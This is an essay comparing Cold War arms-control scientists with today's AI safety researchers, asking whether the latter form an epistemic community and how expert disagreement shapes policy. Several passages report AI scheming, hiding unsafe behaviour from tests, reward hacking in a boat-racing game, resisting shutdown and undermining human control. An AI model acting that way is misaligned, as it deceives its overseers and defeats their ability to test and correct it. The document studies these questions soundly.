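The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 drew on theories of nuclear war, which scientists could not test the way they could check a claim about seismic waves against the next explosion. Adler credits an American community of strategists and scientists with creating the ideas behind the treaty. Some members were physicists who advised the president, while others, such as the economist Thomas Schelling, brought methods from game theory. They argued that a defence against missiles could make both sides less safe.

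Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose two states have 1,000 missiles each, and each feels safe if it could still land 200 after a surprise attack. An attack would destroy 80 percent of the victim's missiles, leaving 200. One state then builds a defence that can shoot down 300 missiles. This would be of little use against a first strike by all 1,000, but it could stop all 200 that survived an attack. To be sure of landing 200 again, the other state needs 500 surviving missiles, and therefore 2,500 in total. That larger force gives its rival a reason to expand as well. In a crisis, the state with the defence might also be tempted to strike first.

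Jerome Wiesner, a member of this community and later Kennedy's science adviser, reached a similar conclusion from a 1957 government study of civil defence. He decided, as Adler quotes him, that no defence effort could prevent enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union was prepared to match it. Most senior officers thought such theories odd because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even aim at Soviet forces.

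American scientists argued against missile defences with Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper opposing them at a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964. Soviet leaders were not quickly persuaded. They were building a defence around Moscow, and when American leaders made the case against such systems at a summit in 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later his government signed a treaty that limited each side to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each.

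Adler stresses that this community was national rather than international. The American government adopted its ideas as the basis for negotiation, and Soviet officials heard them from both fellow scientists and American negotiators. But the timing also fits a simpler explanation, that Soviet leaders may have feared losing a race in defensive technology, whatever they thought of the community's ideas. In June 1968 the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to discuss missile defences, three days after the US Senate had voted to keep funding an American system.

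The strategists' ideas explain the form of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty better than the decision to negotiate it. States usually try to limit an enemy's offensive weapons, but the treaty placed tight, permanent limits on defences, while a separate interim agreement only froze the number of missile launchers. Ikenberry drew a similar distinction for Bretton Woods. The argument is weaker for the ABM Treaty, because the Soviet Union would also have wanted to limit defences if it feared American technology. The strategists' view also did not last in Washington, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

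### Seismologists in Kazakhstan

By the 1980s, disputes over monitoring underground nuclear tests had lasted a quarter of a century. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, call weak monitoring methods both a reason for mutual distrust and a pretext for delay. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended Soviet tests in July 1985 and said that verification would be no obstacle to a ban. The Reagan administration opposed a ban and suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit the two countries had set in 1974.

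On 22 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, proposed to the Soviet Academy of Sciences that they jointly run seismic stations near each country's main test site. The physicist Thomas Cochran led the project, which he describes in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987). Yevgeny Velikhov, the academy's vice-president, obtained his government's approval within six days. The NRDC raised about a million dollars in three weeks, and the first station was running in Kazakhstan by 9 July. Mikhail Sadovsky, one of the two Soviet academicians who agreed to the plan, had argued against the Americans' cavity theory in 1959.

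The stations could help settle the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. Seismic waves lose less energy in the rock beneath the Kazakh site than beneath Nevada, so a Soviet test registers as larger on distant instruments than an American test of the same yield. A wave loses as much energy travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction. The seismologists could therefore use the stations in Kazakhstan to record American tests of known yield, measure the loss, and correct the estimates for Soviet tests. Cochran reported that the preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

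The American half of the project went badly. The US government twice refused to let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed stations around the Nevada test site unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred monitoring method. The Soviets declined, and their visas allowed them only seven days in the country. American seismologists set up temporary stations in Nevada without them.

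Matthew Evangelista attributes this kind of contrast to domestic structure in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a study of how scientists and other activists from both blocs influenced Soviet security policy. Outside experts have difficulty gaining access in a centralised state, because few officials can make decisions and no independent legislature will take up their cause. But if they persuade the leader, policy can change within days. In an open state, experts can lobby legislators, brief journalists and approach donors, but so can their opponents, which dilutes the experts' influence. Evangelista found the same pattern within the Soviet Union. As Gorbachev's reforms opened up Soviet politics, reformers found it easier to speak but harder to get their proposals carried out, because critics in the military could now resist openly.

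Gorbachev wanted a test ban and Reagan did not, so comparing Soviet governments over time gives stronger evidence than comparing Moscow with Washington. Khrushchev's government had also been highly centralised, yet it refused to accept more than three black boxes. Centralisation does not make a leader willing to act, but it lets a willing one act quickly and reverse course just as fast. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it had the Kazakh stations switched off around each explosion, and they were off about half the time in the following weeks. However, the NRDC received advance notice of Soviet tests, which no American had been given before.

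### The case for scepticism

States had strategic reasons for much of what scientists later claimed as their own success. The Soviet Union offered to stop testing in March 1958, nine days after finishing its own large series of tests. In the same year an American working group, whose report the State Department has published, advised against stopping before the current American series was complete. It thought that under a monitored halt after that, the Soviet Union could not improve its weapons much, except small ones, without a great risk of detection. Bethe's panel advised Eisenhower that further testing by both sides would erode the American lead, so Bethe's advice in favour of a ban was also advice about how to keep that lead.

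Scientists also disagreed about the partial test ban of 1963. Teller told senators that if they approved it, they would "have given away the future safety of this country". The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory also opposed it, while the director of Los Alamos supported it only if underground testing continued vigorously. Kennedy could have found eminent physicists to support him if he had wanted to reject the treaty. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

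In 1986 the Soviet government wanted publicity as well as science from the joint monitoring project. The Communist Party's propaganda department had instructions to promote it with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from a seismic station. One of the American seismologists told the *Los Angeles Times*, in *Seismology Experts*, that he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives "other than just scientific", but thought he could still do valuable experiments. Shortly after Moscow approved the stations, the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification. They measured each other's explosions in 1988, but did not agree to a comprehensive test ban until 1996, and that treaty is still not in force.

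Much of the evidence for scientists' influence also comes from the scientists themselves. Cochran called his project a "historic initiative" in a speech accepting an award for it. Adler cites the memoir of James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser; a history of Pugwash by Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders; and a personal communication from Schelling, who also commented on Adler's article. People who attended a meeting can report what they said there, but they are poorly placed to know whether it changed a decision in the Kremlin. The verbatim records that Barth used describe a failure, and they are better evidence than the participants' own accounts.

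### What made influence possible

The most influential scientists already worked for or advised their governments. Two of the three American delegates in 1958 sat on Eisenhower's science advisory committee, and work in a wartime weapons laboratory helped qualify physicists for such posts. Their clearances let them see secret data, and officials had reason to believe they understood the weapons. Velikhov had comparable standing in Moscow, but the NRDC lacked such standing in Washington. It could raise money and obtain an export licence, but it could not get its Soviet partners to the stations in Nevada.

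Arms control also dealt with things scientists could measure. Seismologists could record the waves from underground nuclear tests, and analysts could count missile sites in satellite images. Measurement did not guarantee agreement, as the 1959 test ban talks showed, but it meant that further research could settle the dispute between the two sides.

Scientists had the most effect when leaders wanted a deal. The black boxes became a serious proposal after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Velikhov got approval in six days from Gorbachev, who had already stopped Soviet nuclear tests.

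Writers who compare AI with this record find some of these features in AI too. In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas draws on Adler's work to argue that organised communities of experts could help bring about arms control for military AI. Mauricio Baker considers measurement in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He thinks inspectors could monitor the thousands of specialised chips used in large-scale AI development, and that with enough preparation this need not be harder than the tasks nuclear inspectors managed. But he finds that there is not yet a secure and affordable way to check how a state has used its chips without exposing its secrets, or an initial verification system that governments could expand once they wanted an agreement.

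## Do AI safety researchers meet the criteria of an epistemic community?

AI safety researchers are the group most likely to do for AI what Adler's strategists did for missile defence. They study how advanced AI could cause severe or catastrophic harm, for example if a system helps a terrorist make a biological weapon or if its developers lose control of it. They work in universities, non-profit organisations, government institutes and AI companies. Haas's theory applies to them only if they share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim.

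### Who belongs to the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has the latest estimate of the field's size. It puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, with around 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work. The true number is probably higher, because the author worked from a list of known organisations and later learned of others from readers.

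Published research also points to a larger and looser group. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of accepted papers. AI papers usually have several authors, so 600 people probably did not write them all. Many authors are presumably computer scientists who publish on safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

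AI safety researchers move easily between companies, non-profits and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center, and became head of safety at the US government's AI testing body, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, maps co-authorship in safety research. It describes AI safety as "a space between fields", held together by people with credentials in both universities and companies.

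### Values

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, have made the fullest case that the field shares a moral purpose. In 2024 they published an analysis of its "epistemic culture", meaning the customs by which a group produces knowledge. They examined online forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community".

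Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good, supplied many of the field's members and much of its moral argument. Some of its followers are also longtermists, who think protecting the distant future is among the most important things people can do. On that view, even a small chance of human extinction deserves a great deal of effort. Ahmed and her colleagues describe a typical path into the field, in which a student joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career that might reduce the danger, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the same culture further back, to cybernetics and to transhumanism, the movement to enhance people through technology.

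These findings support the criterion of shared values, but less firmly than the term "epistemic community" suggests. Ahmed and her colleagues define such a community by its shared values and methods of producing knowledge, while Haas also requires shared causal beliefs and a policy aim. Ahmed and her colleagues also studied forums and prize competitions, where the most committed people gather, so a sample of everyone who publishes on safety might have looked quite different.

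Silva's figures suggest that AI safety researchers may not all have similar motives. In 37 percent of safety papers, the abstract does not frame the research in terms of any harm. A researcher can study the inner workings of a language model because she fears that it will deceive people or because she finds the problem interesting, and the paper may read the same either way. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, likewise thinks that members share concerns but not necessarily motives.

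Members may also misdescribe the value they share. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes the concept that researchers say they use from the one that guides their decisions. Most researchers would probably agree that AI safety means preventing harm from AI, but in practice they often treat bias, misinformation and loss of privacy as marginal. The field's distinctive value is therefore the belief that catastrophic harm should come first, a priority that researchers in AI ethics reject.

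### Causal beliefs

The central argument about loss of control, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise, starts from the claim that AI systems will pursue longer-term goals with less supervision as they become more capable. Developers cannot specify those goals exactly, so a system may learn something other than what they intended. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game, and it went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a capable enough system with the wrong goal may try to acquire resources and prevent people from interfering.

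A separate argument concerns misuse and does not require the system to have goals of its own. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen or break into a power grid is dangerous if someone who intends harm can use it. The safety policies of frontier labs reflect both arguments. Silva notes that these policies converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control.

Members agree much less about how likely these outcomes are, and the most eminent scientists in the field are also divided on this. Members disagree about the evidence too. Some experiments seem to show models "scheming", or hiding their aims from the people testing them. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare this work with the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into the animals' gestures. These critics take the risk seriously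 and want better experiments.

Haas counts beliefs about remedies as causal beliefs, and AI safety researchers disagree about these too, even when they agree on the cause of a problem. The largest line of research is interpretability, which tries to understand what happens inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent enthusiasm for one branch of it "misguided", and Google DeepMind has reduced some of its own work in that branch.

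Haas's test of what members would do if anomalies undermined their beliefs is also hard to apply. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that a model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so a pass could be evidence of deception. If either a pass or a failure can be taken as a sign of danger, no test of behaviour can count against researchers' belief in that danger. Researchers can reasonably respond by examining the model's internal computations or designing tests that work even when the model recognises them. Until such methods are reliable, though, it is unclear what result would lead the community to withdraw from the debate.

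### Tests of validity

Peter Haas requires only that members agree among themselves on how to judge a claim. He contrasts this with the usage of Ernst Haas, another political scientist, who expected epistemic communities to accept outside tests. By Peter Haas's standard, a community could qualify even if it judged research entirely through discussion on its own website.

Part of the AI safety field comes close to meeting the criteria of an epistemic community. Many researchers publish first on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality, or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, they must earn the trust of existing members, and working on the subject professionally is not enough. Both forums provide fast and detailed criticism. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about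 three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Machine learning researchers of all kinds now circulate papers before review, and many complain that overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviewing.

Critics on a forum are mostly people who already accept its premises. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not submit papers to ordinary machine learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover published methods. Transformer's main funder also pays for much of the work that its article criticises, which gives the criticism some extra weight.

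Ahmed and her colleagues found that forecasting was one of the community's main ways of producing knowledge, which raises a different difficulty. A prediction about next year's models can be scored once that year is over, but no one can score a prediction of human extinction in time to use the result.

The growth in conference papers shows that safety research as a whole is no longer outside peer review, but reviewers mostly see work on its less alarming subjects. Interpretability, attempts to make models misbehave, and training methods that shape their behaviour account for 72 percent of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva identified. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, deal mainly with the subjects closest to the field's warnings of catastrophe, which are scheming, methods of controlling untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk.

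The figure of 28 probably exaggerates the gap. Silva's models assigned each paper one main subject based only on its title and abstract, so a study of how to detect deception inside a model might count as interpretability. This method is less likely to explain why about 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated measurements and only about 1 percent study people. Automated measurements let other researchers repeat a test, but they cannot show how a model will affect the people who use it.

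Navaie argues that safety research needs stricter standards than the rest of the discipline. Most AI researchers try to show what a system can do and report its average performance, whereas safety researchers must show what a system will not do, even when somebody tries to provoke it. If a model behaves well in 99.9 percent of trials, the remaining 0.1 percent matters more than the average. Safety researchers also cannot learn by letting the worst failure happen, as an engineer might load a test bridge until it collapses.

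To see how far current practice falls short, Navaie coded ten papers:

| Feature | Papers with it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0 |
| Full disclosure of methods and materials | 1 |
| Complete reporting of results | 1 |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Substantive statement of limitations or remaining risk | 9 |

Navaie coded the papers alone and has a remedy to promote, and ten papers is a very small sample. The count of zero is also weaker evidence than it seems, because other researchers replicate a finding only after it is published. A new paper can report an outside audit, but it can hardly cite a replication of its own findings. A fairer test would follow papers for several years and count how many of their findings other teams had checked. Navaie is preparing a larger study of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

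The proposed remedy is a code of eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Conferences, funders and companies would score research against it. A four-level scale would let researchers withhold details that could help an attacker or expose a trade secret. The code would make claims easier for outsiders to check, but it would not certify any system as safe. Navaie treats adoption as a coordination problem, because the first laboratory to accept the extra work would fall behind its competitors.

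A researcher still saw a need to propose such a code in 2026, which suggests that the field had not settled its tests of validity. Researchers who publish at conferences and those who publish on forums can both judge research, but they may not accept the same claims. Soviet and American seismologists were in much the same position in 1959.

### Policy aim

Outsiders tend to see a clear programme among AI safety researchers. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes people who warn of existential risk as wanting more research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and strategies for containing AI worldwide. But that description is based on a single manifesto-like text for each of three rival groups, a method more likely to find a coherent programme than disagreement within a group.

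Frazier saw no such programme in 2024, and thought the community's influence would depend on whether it organised around a specific agenda. He judged that a 2023 open letter calling for a moratorium on developing more powerful systems had done nothing to slow their development.

Members broadly agree that governments and companies should pay for more safety research and test advanced models for dangerous abilities. They disagree about what to do if the dangers are real. Some want to halt development, while others prefer rules that let a company proceed until its model crosses a danger threshold and then require it to add safeguards or stop. Company leaders who say they worry about catastrophe also argue that they must build powerful AI before less careful rivals do.

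The earlier illustration, in which a state loses 200 from an accident and 10 from restraint, shows how people who agree about the danger can disagree about a pause. Suppose two researchers both put the probability of an accident at 0.10. The first expects rival states to join a pause, which would remove the danger. The state would then lose 10 from restraint but avoid an expected loss of 20. The second expects the rivals to carry on, so that a pause by one state would only reduce the probability to 0.08. The state would still lose 10 but avoid an expected loss of only 4. The second researcher might well advise the government to keep going and spend more on safety. The two researchers disagree about how governments behave, and expertise in AI does not qualify either of them to settle that question.

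### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is the closest thing the field has to agreed knowledge. The government of Singapore convened scientists in April 2025 and May 2026, and each meeting led to a report. The 2025 report divided technical research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 report added a fourth, society's resilience when prevention fails, because incidents of misuse and malfunction had become more common.

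The second report lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Of the 14 members of its steering committee, six came from North American organisations, five from Chinese ones and three from Singapore. The committee included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei contributed, as did officials from AI safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. A Singaporean regulator supplied four of the seven members of the secretariat. Being listed as a contributor is weaker evidence of agreement than voting for or signing each conclusion, but few other documents on AI safety have brought together people from so many competing organisations.

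They agreed mostly on where to direct research. The 2026 report does state some findings, for example that AI models score higher than experts with doctorates on some tests of knowledge about biological and chemical weapons, and that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones. The contributors also say that models' ability to undermine human control has become a practical obstacle to safety testing. But they call the text a consensus on technical research priorities and "not a policy document". They list setting thresholds for unacceptable risk and "clear, operationalizable red lines" among the problems that still need research.

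In the 1986 ozone assessment, scientists agreed on a conditional forecast that DuPont's own scientists could check. The Singapore reports contain no comparable forecast, such as an estimated probability that developing AI at the present rate would lead to catastrophe. In the terms of the illustration, the contributors agree that *p* is worth measuring but do not say whether it is above or below the threshold for restraint.

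The wide membership probably helps explain this caution. The steering committee included both the head of the Frontier Model Forum, which represents frontier labs, and Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. They could agree on research because, in the report's words, sharing much of it serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost", whereas restraint would cost the companies a great deal.

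A companion report goes somewhat further towards common practice. It sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. For example, an agent should have no more access than its task requires, and people should be able to interrupt it. These principles are the kind of shared practice that Haas includes in a policy enterprise, although they draw heavily on what leading companies already do.

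The organisers present the Singapore text as a complement to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) review evidence about the risks themselves. The report's writers include Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for doubting predictions of catastrophe. Agreement among people with such different views should carry more weight with a minister, but it is weaker evidence that AI safety researchers form a community of their own.

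### A smaller community inside the field

A group within AI safety research might form an epistemic community even if the field as a whole does not, just as Haas allowed that Keynesians could form one within the economics profession. The best candidates are the researchers who work directly on loss of control. They test models for dangerous abilities, look for scheming, and design ways to use models they do not trust. Many of them work at non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, at AI safety institutes, or on safety teams in frontier labs.

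AI safety researchers have much of the cohesion that Cross associates with influence. They train in the same programmes, one of which now has an acceptance rate nearly as low as Harvard's. They read the same forums, and many live near each other in London or around San Francisco. Transformer raises the concern that such closeness can lead members to mistake groupthink for truth, which is also the weakness of Cross's argument for social ties.

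In Haas's research on pollution in the Mediterranean, natural scientists joined forces with an epistemic community of ecologists. They shared some but not all of its causal beliefs and policy concerns, and Haas classed them as allies instead of members. Many interpretability researchers may likewise be allies of the smaller group of researchers who fear loss of control.

However, the narrower claim becomes circular if the group is defined as those who agree. Haas's list of the ozone community has a similar problem. Defining the group by its work avoids this, but some of the disagreements then return, since people who test models for scheming still differ over whether to pause AI development.

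A broader objection is that "AI safety" has no settled meaning. Frazier compares the community to a lump of play-doh shaped by whoever held it last. Navaie uses "safety" for the whole effort to prevent harm and "alignment" for the technical problem of making capable systems behave acceptably. Silva deliberately uses a narrower definition than the *International AI Safety Report* does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to count all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, partly so that governments also hear from the researchers who do that work.

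AI safety researchers could form an epistemic community without an agreed definition of AI safety, because Haas identifies communities by what their members believe rather than by what they call themselves. But the lack of a definition weakens the researchers' authority. In Haas's account, professional credentials and tests of validity keep outsiders from claiming the same standing. An official who wanted advice on the ozone layer could look for someone with a record in atmospheric chemistry, but an official who asks for an AI safety expert may get a specialist in the inner workings of models, a philosopher or a lawyer, and has no obvious way to tell which of them is qualified to judge whether a model is dangerous.

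### A verdict on each criterion

The smaller group comes closer to Haas's definition than the field does, but neither meets it in full.

| Criterion | The field as a whole | Researchers working on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Partly met: members want to prevent harm but do not all put catastrophe first | Met |
| Causal beliefs | Partly met: members recognise similar dangers but dispute their likelihood and the remedies | Mostly met for the dangers, not for the remedies |
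| Tests of validity | Not met: conferences and forums apply different standards | Partly met: members accept each other's methods, but independent checks are rare |
| Policy aim | Met for research and testing only | Met for research and testing only |

The last criterion matters most for cooperation between states. AI safety researchers agree closely enough to persuade a government that it should study and test for loss of control, but they do not agree on what it should ask a rival state to give up.

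## What happens when eminent AI scientists disagree in public?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could lead to human extinction, but LeCun considers that fear baseless. Officials cannot dismiss any of the three as unqualified. Other prominent critics of the warnings include Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton. The six disagree about when very powerful AI might arrive, what would make it dangerous and what governments should do, and who agrees with whom depends on the question.

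### Timing, mechanism and policy

According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable. LeCun and Marcus doubt that the companies' main method can produce such a machine. LeCun argues that a language model, which learns mostly from text, will never understand the physical world as well as a cat does, and he wants to build systems that learn to predict what happens around them. Marcus thinks neural networks will not reason reliably until researchers combine them with explicit rules and symbols. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and argue that hospitals and factories will take decades to reorganise around it, however fast companies invent it.

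The scientists also disagree about how AI could cause harm. Bengio accepts the argument that a capable system with goals of its own may resist being switched off. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals. LeCun replies that people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals, and that intelligence alone would not give a machine the same wish. He expects engineers to choose its objectives and improve its safeguards by trial and error, as they did with aircraft. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations can keep control of a system with imperfect goals by limiting what it may do and monitoring it. Marcus worries more about people misusing unreliable machines than about machines pursuing their own goals.

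Scientists' views on how fast AI will progress are a poor guide to their views on policy. Marcus, for example, expects slower progress than the companies claim, yet in 2023 he urged the US Senate to create an agency that could review AI systems before their release. LeCun wants governments to regulate the uses of AI and leave research alone. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to get better at withstanding accidents and attacks, and they warn that restricting who may build powerful models would concentrate power. Hinton and Bengio want governments to be able to constrain development itself.

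News reports often reduce these positions to "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0 percent for LeCun, about 50 percent for Hinton and almost 100 percent for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hinton has also given an estimate of 10 percent, which is hard to reconcile with 50 percent, though he has said that he lowers his own estimate to allow for colleagues who disagree.

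*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports estimates from other researchers, who attach different conditions to their numbers. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent but gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger and Irving may not disagree, since a risk of 10 percent in ten years is compatible with 50 percent in a century.

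Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no earlier extinctions to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk, and success at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction. They are right that the estimates are imprecise. But a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide what to do, and doing nothing also involves an assumption about the risk.

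### What surveys show

The views of a few famous people are weak evidence of how opinion is distributed among researchers. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. The organisers invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI venues in 2023 and analysed the answers of 1,580, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

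The survey asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was about 18 percent. Across three wordings of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a figure of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. These estimates cover futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, as well as extinction.

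Respondents did not agree on a remedy. When asked what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic over the next five years, 34 percent chose faster than at present, 34 percent chose slower and 29 percent chose the current pace. But 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety. Like the narrower group of safety researchers, they agreed far more on studying the risk than on restraining development.

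Their forecasts of timing depended heavily on wording. The median respondent gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. But when the organisers asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. A minister could make the same respondents look alarmed by quoting only 2042, or relaxed by quoting only 2098.

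Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and the organisers think researchers at frontier labs are underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Self-selection clearly affected the results from an audience at Harvard, most of whom presumably came because the subject interested them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate before the event was about 50 percent, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since someone can think a disaster has a 10 percent chance and still worry most about something more likely.

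*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about a nearer and broader kind of catastrophe. They judged that, without a change of course, 18 of 24 types of risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Such harm included, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. A severe cyber-attack could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone, so these answers do not directly support Hinton's warning.

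The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts alongside "superforecasters", who have an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of the forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI might assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 percent. But the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

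The institute sometimes asks panelists to predict what other panelists will say, and the results are easy to misread. It corrected one of its reports after critics objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. In the corrected text, the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to judge in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. This is not the same as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress. The two numbers might be close if everyone were certain that rapid progress would be obvious when it came, but the panel's answer could also reflect an expectation that experts will still disagree in 2030.

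### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk from AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. The answers clustered around two views of AI. Respondents who saw it as a "controllable tool" tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can turn them off, while those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

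The table gives average agreement with some of Field's statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
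| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and people in industry were divided on most of these statements, but 77 percent of all respondents agreed with the last one. The safety researchers' averages deserve little weight. They are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

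Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21 percent of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because a scientist who finds the subject implausible has little reason to read about it.

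Field's own experiment is some evidence against his explanation. He gave each respondent one of four short texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and he found no significant difference between the texts. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main problem, the texts would probably have changed opinions more.

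### One decision, two camps

Scientific dissent can affect officials by lowering their confidence, giving them a reason to wait, or letting them choose the expert whose advice suits them. The earlier illustration, in which an accident costs each state 200 and restraint costs it 10, shows how each of these works. Suppose one camp of scientists puts the probability of an accident at 0.01 and a rival camp puts it at 0.30. If a leader gives the alarmed camp a weight of *w*, the combined estimate is

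0.30*w* + 0.01(1 − *w*),

which exceeds the threshold of 0.05 when *w* is greater than about 0.14. A leader who thinks the alarmed camp has even a one-in-five chance of being right should choose restraint, although the sceptics are four times as likely to be right. So the decision depends on whom the leader trusts, and a leader who dislikes restraint need only find a reason to put the weight below 14 percent. If restraint costs 25 instead of 10, the necessary weight rises to about 40 percent. This makes expensive measures much more vulnerable to dissent than cheap ones.

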